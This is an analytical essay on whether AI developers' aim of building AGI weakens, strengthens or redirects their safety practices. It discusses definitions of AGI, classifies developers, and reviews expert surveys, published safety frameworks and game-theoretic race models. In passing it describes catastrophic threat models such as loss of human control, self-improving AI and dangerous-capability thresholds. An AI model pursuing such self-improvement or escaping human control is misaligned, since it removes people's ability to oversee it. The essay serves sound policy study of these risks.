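# Whether AI developers' focus on AGI shapes their safety practices

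## What counts as a focus on AGI, and what counts as a safety practice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A handful of companies exist to build it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the purest case, since it was still selling nothing in mid-2026. Other companies train similar models for other reasons. Cohere sells AI to businesses, NVIDIA makes chips, and G42 builds AI capacity in the United Arab Emirates.

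Safety practices are the measures a company takes against harm from its models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use them, publishing what it knows about the risks, or setting rules for release. Any of these companies could do harm with its models, and most take some of these measures. Safety practices are distinct from the amount of harm that occurs, which also depends on luck.

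People disagree about whether aiming for AGI changes a developer's safety practices. One view is that a company set on AGI will skimp on safety to get there before its rivals, and another is that only people who expect AGI will prepare for what it might do. Testing either view requires first deciding which companies are set on AGI and what would count as skimping.

### AGI and superintelligence

The term "AGI" is older than OpenAI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a brief on the definitions that Gubrud was writing about international security. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001 for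 the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must act largely on its own and is judged by its performance at paid work. A system that needed a person to direct each step would not qualify, however well it reasoned, but one that did most jobs on its own would qualify even if it thought nothing like a human. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey paper discussed below, records that by 2023 OpenAI was also using a looser definition, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder, citing reporting by The Information, described a stranger definition in OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, based partly on profit. It also requires that the systems be able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early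 investors.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers a rival definition in its 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme. The scheme grades a system on how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can handle, without reference to the economy. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" general system does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a narrow virtuoso system. The scheme measures autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition, on a separate scale.

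In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure AI systems against people. They split cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give a range of private tasks to an AI system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the share of those people the system beats, giving it a score for each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly everyone in it. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further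 scrutiny before drawing a conclusion.

So the two companies could look at one system and disagree about whether it is AGI. Even DeepMind's own standard varies. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, DeepMind's 2025 report on technical AGI safety concerns systems at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, two levels above "competent". One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is stricter still, requiring AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

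Many people use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. DeepMind's "superhuman" level is the nearest thing to a measurable threshold for it, although that level requires only outperforming all humans, not outperforming them greatly. The word has become common in developers' writing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in April 2026 of a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer that talks less about AGI than it used to may therefore now be aiming for superintelligence, so a focus on either can be classified as a focus on AGI.

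*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another problem with DeepMind's levels. DeepMind wrote them, the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company, and no fixed procedure governs revisions. OpenAI also wrote its own definition. So when a developer announces that it is building AGI, outsiders learn what it is working toward but not how far it thinks it has to go, and the developer can change what counts as AGI.

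### Four versions of the claim

"A focus on AGI affects safety" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often evidence against another.

Saying that a focus on AGI shapes safety practices can mean that it weakens them. If the first developer to build AGI wins an enormous prize, each month spent on testing gives rivals more time to get there first. This pressure is called the race dynamic. OpenAI raised the concern early, in its charter, which warns that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

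A focus on AGI may also strengthen safety practice. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that progress on safety and on capability often has to come together, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Safe Superintelligence argues that having no product to ship lets it insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Both companies have an interest in being believed, and neither offers a comparison to support its argument. There is no equally rich and skilled developer indifferent to AGI to compare OpenAI with.

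Third, a focus on AGI might redirect safety work from everyday risks to catastrophic ones. A developer that expects AGI might concentrate on preventing biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting discriminatory output or insecure code written by its model. Researchers would then conclude that the focus strengthens safety if they measured only the work on catastrophic risks, and that it weakens safety if they measured only the work on everyday ones.

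Finally, the focus on AGI may make no difference by itself. Developers that aim at AGI also tend to have the strongest models, a lot of money and a great deal of public attention, and any of these could explain how they behave. This possibility is the hardest to rule out, because simply comparing AGI-focused developers with the rest can't separate the effect of the focus from the effects of these other factors. Better evidence would come from comparing developers that have equally capable models but different aims, or from studying one developer before and after it changed its aim.

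Redirection is compatible with weakening on one practice and strengthening on another, so a verdict is of little use unless it names the practice.

### Three signs of a focus on AGI

A developer's stated goal cannot be the only test of whether it focuses on AGI, because a mission statement is easy to write. Two other signs are where its money and computing power go and what work it gives up for the goal. The second is harder to fake, since a company that closes a promising business to free up researchers gives up the income that business might have earned.

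A developer counts as AGI-focused if it declares AGI or superintelligence as its main goal and directs most of its resources to it. In doubtful cases, the test is whether it has given up other work for that goal. A developer whose main declared aim is something else counts as having other goals, however large its models are. Companies that have announced the AGI goal but depend on another business for their income count as mixed.

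Safe Superintelligence easily meets the test for a focus on AGI. In August 2025, its website said it had "one goal and one product" and promised that product cycles would not distract it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company still had no product, and that it planned to use Nvidia's investment to multiply its computing power by ten within twelve months. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that by late August the company had raised a total of $7 billion and might be about to show something. If the company starts to sell a model, the third sign will weaken, because it will then have product cycles to manage.

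OpenAI is a less clear case because its spending is harder to interpret than its declared goal. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it in a policy agenda that June. Altman concedes that the company looks odd for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A company betting on AGI would behave this way, but Altman attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity, which requires cheap AI for everybody. The computing power that answers ChatGPT users' questions is also not obviously used to pursue AGI.

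The projects OpenAI has given up are mixed evidence of a focus on AGI. Early in 2026 it dropped its video model Sora and the app built on it, as part of cuts to server-intensive "side projects", while xAI and Google continued with their video models. *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, in The Information, reports the decision, though its title suggests that OpenAI may reverse it. OpenAI also cut back a deal with Disney and the Atlas web browser, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story. But the freed staff and computing power went to another product, Codex, in the coding market, where Anthropic had got ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI also broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, links the move to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots, now that OpenAI's general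 models were starting to run them. The move could be a retreat from a side project or a bet that one general system will do everything. OpenAI's declared goal and probably its spending indicate a focus on AGI, but the third sign, what it has given up, is inconclusive.

In *New Survey*, the 2023 summary of their survey of experts, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "AGI labs" because building AGI was their stated goal. They also included Microsoft and Meta because these companies did similar research, such as training very large general-purpose models. This was sensible for a survey about what such developers should do, since building a model to sell office software doesn't make it less dangerous. But the grouping is unsuitable for testing whether a developer's purpose matters, because it combines companies with different purposes.

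The table applies the three signs as of December 2026. "Own words" means the company's published statement of its goal supports the entry. "Described by others" means an outside source reports the goal. Provisional entries rest only on the company's main business, a remark by an executive, or the name of a team or document, and a clear statement from the company could overturn them. A dash means there is no firm evidence for or against the sign.

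| Developer | Declared goal or main business | Money, computing power and work given up | Class, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Buys computing power well ahead of revenue; cut Sora and other projects, partly for a coding product | AGI-focused (own words) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence and nothing else | No product in July 2026; plans ten times the computing power within a year | AGI-focused (own words) |
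| Anthropic | AGI, according to Schuett and colleagues; its chief executive prefers "powerful AI" | Large sales to software developers and businesses | AGI-focused (described by others) |
| Google DeepMind | AGI, according to Schuett and colleagues | One division of Google, which has many other businesses | AGI-focused as a division (described by others) |
| Magic | Coding models; calls its safety policy an "AGI Readiness Policy" | – | AGI-focused (provisional) |
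| DeepSeek | Presents itself as an AGI research company | – | AGI-focused (provisional) |
| xAI | "Understand the universe" | Kept its video work when OpenAI cut Sora | Unsettled |
| Z.ai | Language models | – | Unsettled |
| Meta | Social networks and advertising; "personal superintelligence" since July 2025 | – | Mixed (described by others) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing; a superintelligence team since November 2025 | – | Mixed (provisional) |
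| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing; its chief executive named AGI as an aim in 2025 | – | Mixed (provisional) |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing; has a group with AGI in its name | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| Mistral | Models for businesses and governments | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| Cohere | AI for businesses | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| IBM | Business software and services | – | Other goals (provisional) |
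| NVIDIA | Chips | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| Naver | Search and online services in South Korea | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| G42 | AI and cloud computing in the United Arab Emirates | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| Writer | AI for businesses | – | Other goals (provisional) |
| AI21 | Language models for businesses | – | Other goals (provisional) |

Only the top two rows of the table are well supported, and OpenAI's has a gap. The classifications at either end are probably still right, since it would take a great deal of evidence to show that IBM exists to build AGI. The classifications in the middle are less certain. If a difference between the groups disappears when Meta or xAI is moved from one group to another, it is weak evidence about the effect of a focus on AGI.

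### How the classification goes wrong

One mistake is to treat AGI branding as evidence of an AGI goal. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI's plans now include chips, data centres, wearable devices, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the sale of computing power, all under the name "personal AGI". Some of these would make sense for a company that wasn't pursuing AGI. Amazon's AGI group builds models for Amazon's cloud customers. Magic's AGI Readiness Policy commits the company to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier *coding* models. A useful check is to remove "AGI" from the description of a company's work and ask whether the company would still do the same work. Amazon very likely would, whereas Safe Superintelligence would have no reason to exist.

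A developer can also be wrongly left out because it uses another name for AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he avoids "AGI" because the term is imprecise and carries too much hype, and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for long stretches. Such a system would meet any of the definitions above short of superintelligence. Anthropic's commercial success doesn't disqualify it either, since excluding developers that sell a lot to businesses would leave few developers besides Safe Superintelligence in the AGI-focused group. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures that 爱范儿 repeats.

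Developers' goals change, so the table is dated. Microsoft was among the developers with other goals until it set up its superintelligence team in November 2025. OpenAI may be moving away from its focus on AGI. Euronews (2026) compared the company's 2018 charter with Altman's 2026 principles and found that AGI had gone from being the central focus to being one part of a wider roll-out of AI. The wording partly supports this, since "AGI" appears a dozen times in the charter and twice in the principles. But one of those two uses is in the mission statement, and Altman also writes of "truly general AI" and of superintelligence, so this looks more like a change of emphasis than of goal.

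Some large companies have divisions with different goals. Google DeepMind, for example, pursues AGI inside a company that sells advertising, phones and cloud computing. Meta's row depends on a July 2025 blog post, "Personal Superintelligence", in which Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. The Future of Life Institute counts that as a start but found no strategy for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For companies like these, it matters who wrote the safety policy and which products it covers. DeepMind's researchers may draft a policy that governs models that Google's product teams release, in which case the focus on AGI is the division's but the safety practice is the parent company's.

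### Safety practices, as experts saw them in 2023

The fullest early list of safety practices comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey by Schuett and colleagues. The paper defines the practices as internal policies, processes and structures intended to reduce risk. The team gathered 50 of them from what the labs already did or planned to do, from the research literature and from conversations with colleagues. They ran the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, when no settled standard existed, and 51 of the 92 experts they invited from AGI labs, universities and civil society responded. Each rated statements of the form "AGI labs should…" on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

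The practices cover most of a model's life. Before training, a developer would assess the risks and perhaps register a very large run with the government. Before release, it would test for dangerous capabilities such as manipulation or power-seeking, commission outside audits, and hire red teams to attack the model and find its failures. After release, it would monitor use, restrict access where necessary, and report accidents and near misses. Other practices concern the company more than the model. The developer would protect itself against espionage, appoint a chief risk officer, and have an internal audit team that reports to the board. A few practices involve restraint, such as pausing development when sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear.

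A majority of the experts supported all but one of the 50 practices. The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given practice while 4.6% disagreed. For seven practices, including risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red teaming, 98% agreed. The one without majority support must be notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, since 28.9% were neutral on it, 15.8% did not know and 13.2% disagreed. The most opposed practice, at 16.2%, was a rule against deploying models much more capable than any that exist. Treating internal use of a model with the same care as public release ranked 45th.

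Respondents from AGI labs agreed more than the others did, with an average of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. This is weak support for the idea that people close to the goal of AGI take its risks seriously. The difference held for the average across all items but not for any single practice. The sample consisted of hand-picked specialists in AGI safety, so it cannot represent laboratory staff at large. Of the 33 who let the team publish their names, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The "AGI lab" category also included Microsoft and Meta. Agreeing that a laboratory should do something also doesn't show that the laboratory does it. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had increased agreement, since few people object to an audit before anyone has specified who would carry it out and who would pay for it.

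The list is also slanted, since none of its 50 statements mentions discrimination, privacy or the safety of children. A developer that worked hard on those but did little about catastrophic risk would score badly. This is not a fault in a survey about AGI labs, and the team thought many of the practices would suit other developers as well. But using the list as a general measure of safety would bias the result towards developers that worry about AGI.

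### What a safety framework contains

Since 2023 many of these practices have moved into safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

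A typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a disaster. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, the point at which its model could help cause the disaster. It must test its models against the threshold thoroughly, because a model will seem safer than it is if the tests miss some of its capabilities. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards against misuse and tighten its security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

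In OpenAI's version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

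A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model, as a last resort, if safeguards cannot adequately control its risks. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve describe some deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy, which a developer could also use to loosen it.

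The threats developers choose to track offer some initial support for the redirection claim. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which are things a business customer would worry about. NVIDIA lists both kinds, with unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The pattern is inconsistent, though, because Microsoft and Amazon, which were business suppliers long before they trained large models, cover much the same catastrophic threats as OpenAI.

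The pause commitment doesn't match the classes either. NVIDIA's and G42's frameworks include conditions for halting development, but xAI's does not. Safe Superintelligence, the developer most focused on AGI, is missing from METR's list of published frameworks. The list is also becoming a poorer guide to what developers would do voluntarily, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, whether or not they are trying to build AGI.

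## How a focus on AGI could weaken, strengthen or redirect safety work

Safety frameworks don't correspond closely to developers' goals, possibly because expecting AGI gives people reasons both to hurry and to be careful. They may want to build the first AGI because they think it will be worth a fortune, but also want time to test it because they think it could end in disaster. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they believe both. Only evidence can settle which reason has more influence, so each argument has to lead to a prediction that could be proved wrong.

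### A race with one prize

The best-known account of how haste could damage safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its short mathematical model, n teams each try to build the first AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

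A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The remaining quantity, µ, is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that dropping a few precautions seldom changes who wins.

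Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at the same safety level, s, and one lowers its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team whenever s is above 0.5. Starting from total safety, both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%, although both rank a disaster as the worst outcome. In general, the teams settle at s = µ/(en), or at total safety if µ is at least as large as en.

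Knowledge changes the result. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the two-team example a team with capability x now chooses a safety level of x/2, so weak teams gamble more. The stronger team wins, its capability averages two thirds, and its safety level therefore averages one third, which makes the chance of disaster 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because with any more precautions the weaker team could overtake it by dropping its own. The average lead is one third, and the chance of disaster is again 67%. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for a few other cases:

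| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but reduces it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is rarely weak when there are many teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger was lowest when teams didn't know any team's capability, including their own.

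All the teams in the model are the same kind, but teams with different purposes would plausibly have different values of e. If a rival builds AGI first, Safe Superintelligence has lost its only purpose, whereas NVIDIA may well have made money by selling the rival its chips.

### How well the model fits AI companies

The assumption of a single winner is doubtful. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) is about the United States and China, but much of its evidence concerns companies. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later, because rivals knew where to look once they saw that the approach worked. AI products also have few network effects (they gain little usefulness from having more users), so customers can switch easily. If second place pays nearly as well as first,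 e is low and developers have little reason to cut corners.

Arbel and Tokson concede that AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a lasting one, though they doubt it. Their doubt seemed more plausible in May 2026 than it did by September, when Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such self-improvement was starting across the industry. Whether or not they are right, developers act on what they believe they would gain by being first. A large part of focusing on AGI is believing that there is a finish line and that crossing it first matters enormously.

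The model also assumes that safety work always slows developers down. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, likewise assumes that safe developers spend more and move more slowly. But some safety work improves the product. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as safety research that also makes money. Developers in a race would keep RLHF and drop work that no customer pays for, such as an extra month of tests for dangerous capabilities, or security against thefts that nobody has yet attempted.

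Teams in the model choose once and can't respond to each other, unlike companies that watch one another's releases. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can see whether the other has stopped. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop if the other does too, so the problem is coordination. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly reject the idea that racing is the best choice whatever one's opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

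The finding about ignorance may not hold if firms can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, and mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. Openness may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether rivals can respond to restraint with restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, which would undermine the openness developers need to slow down together.

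*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. It finds that adding firms increases the resources that go to speed. Past a certain number, firms race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. That would explain how some executives can honestly warn about AGI while spending billions on it.

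Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing labs with three labs under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while the labs under the common rule take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize, while each lab still bears only part of the risk it creates, closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. That figure falls to 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, and it is lower still if one averages over the order in which one removes the two causes. The exact sizes mean little because the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario. The more interesting result is that the risk falls from 75% to about 54% when every racing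 lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, compared with about 4% under the common rule. If that is even roughly right, a developer could devote five times as much computing power to safety research and still neglect its pace, the practice that matters most.

Direct evidence about behaviour is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants to play a simple race. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The team had predicted that a higher risk would make people play safer, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices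 either. However, an unplanned analysis found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. Being ahead seemed to make players safer, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The participants were volunteers playing a game, with no company at stake.

If the race for AGI weakens safety, we would expect AGI-focused developers to test for less time, or release with fewer safeguards, when a rival catches up. We would expect them to cut safety work that no customer pays for first, and developers with other goals but equally capable models to cut less. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment if its rivals don't keep a similar one, would be written evidence of competitive pressure. But if AGI-focused developers test for just as long when a rival is close behind, or if all developers cut safety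 work equally, then the race for AGI isn't what weakens safety.

### Arguments for pressing on

A developer could also accept risks because it thinks AGI will do so much good. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the upside was so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, delay also harms people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats the benefits as justifying every risk, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it would act as if the risks were existential. But a developer that expects a larger benefit can justify taking more risk, and nobody can check the benefit beforehand.

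William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI smarter than people, describes an example of this reasoning in *Principles for the AGI Race*. When OpenAI was drafting its first safety framework, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might ever want to release a system at the "Critical" risk level, meaning one that could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. Saunders would want the benefits to far exceed the harms before imposing a serious risk on other people. He would reject benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms, but ten times might be enough after independent review.

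The argument from benefits favours building AGI soon, but doesn't by itself favour being first. If AGI will help everybody whoever builds it, then the enmity between teams (e) in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is close to zero, and the teams have no reason to race. So a developer motivated mainly by the benefits should keep accepting risks even when it has a long lead, whereas one motivated by the race should take fewer. If developers with long leads reliably use them for more testing, the benefits are not their main motive.

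The other argument for pressing on is that a careful developer has to be among those building the most capable models. OpenAI wrote in its charter that advocating policy and safety would not be enough without being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic gave more detailed reasons in a 2023 statement. It argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. Anthropic also acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

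It has never been clear how close to the front a developer needs to be. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but not in the lead, to avoid speeding up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic influences other companies more effectively from the lead, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

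The reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because there will always be a rival who seems less careful. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* therefore asks developers to name observable facts that would make them stop. Saunders also asks for an exit plan, and suggests that a realistic one would be to stop making models more capable and make the existing ones more reliable. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but this condition depends on the company's beliefs, so it is of little use to outsiders.

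In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would rather pause now and negotiate, but accepts some version of the argument and would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing, if the talks failed and China kept racing.

If the frontier argument is right, a developer will hold back only for as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks fits this prediction, since Amodei described a race in which American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It would be evidence against the prediction if a developer delayed knowing that a rival would overtake it.

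### Why expecting AGI might make a developer careful

Developers justify building AGI by arguing that somebody will build it and that how they do so affects how dangerous it is. OpenAI argues for releasing systems gradually, so that people can get used to weaker models and find out what goes wrong while the stakes are low, rather than having only one chance to get AGI right. Amodei argues that if one successful company publishes its safety methods and attracts the best people by being responsible, others will copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence.

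A company that expects AGI has a reason to study disasters that no product has yet caused. It hires people who worry about them, and those people write the tests, set the thresholds and object at meetings, as Saunders did. They also plan further ahead than sales staff would. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the possibilities that making advanced AI safe would be fairly easy, take a great scientific effort or be impossible. In the last case, its job would be to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and policy, many of which need work from across the company.

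The race models partly support this mechanism. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and can sustain restraint but not a permanent race when it is high. So a firm that takes the danger seriously has a selfish reason for restraint that a firm expecting only better office software lacks. But both firms have to see it that way, and in *Racing to Ruin*, both race until disaster if each has too little trust that its rival is rational. The models also differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a rule binding everyone.

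If expecting AGI strengthens safety practice, AGI-focused developers should do more unprofitable safety work than developers with other goals and equally capable models, and they should start it before a law requires it or a customer asks for it. If IBM or Amazon did as much with equally capable models, the expectation of AGI would be adding nothing to safety practice.

### The objection to safety research inside AGI labs

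Some critics think this research does more to speed up the race to AGI than to improve safety. Part of their argument is that methods such as RLHF make models pleasant and obedient enough to sell, and that the sales pay for larger models, which then arrive sooner. Anthropic answers that later safety methods were built on RLHF, and that developers may invest more in safety if they see that it is profitable. Anthropic could be right about this even if RLHF also speeds up the race.

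Critics also complain that a respected safety team improves a company's image. They say it reassures the public, helps the company argue against stricter rules, and attracts idealistic engineers who might otherwise have stayed away. Some of those engineers end up doing ordinary product work. In the critics' view, a safety team that can't stop a release has a role close to ceremonial. Defenders reply that safety researchers inside the company can see what it is doing, influence the colleagues who build the models, and blow the whistle if necessary.

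Saunders's account supports both sides. Staff objections led to a commitment on dangerous systems. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to release and could override the advisory group, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left. Saunders is a disappointed insider who resigned over the company's leadership, though the account is specific. If the critics are right, safety teams' findings will almost never delay or change a release, and the teams will mostly publish methods that also improve products. Several costly delays prompted by a safety team's objection would be hard to reconcile with the critics' view.

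### Distant catastrophe and ordinary harm

A developer has a limited number of safety researchers. If its leaders believe that AGI is close and could kill millions, testing whether a model helps with a bioweapon will seem a better use of those researchers' time than testing whether it gives biased hiring advice, because the possible loss is much larger. Work on bias can therefore shrink even if everyone at the developer thinks it is important.

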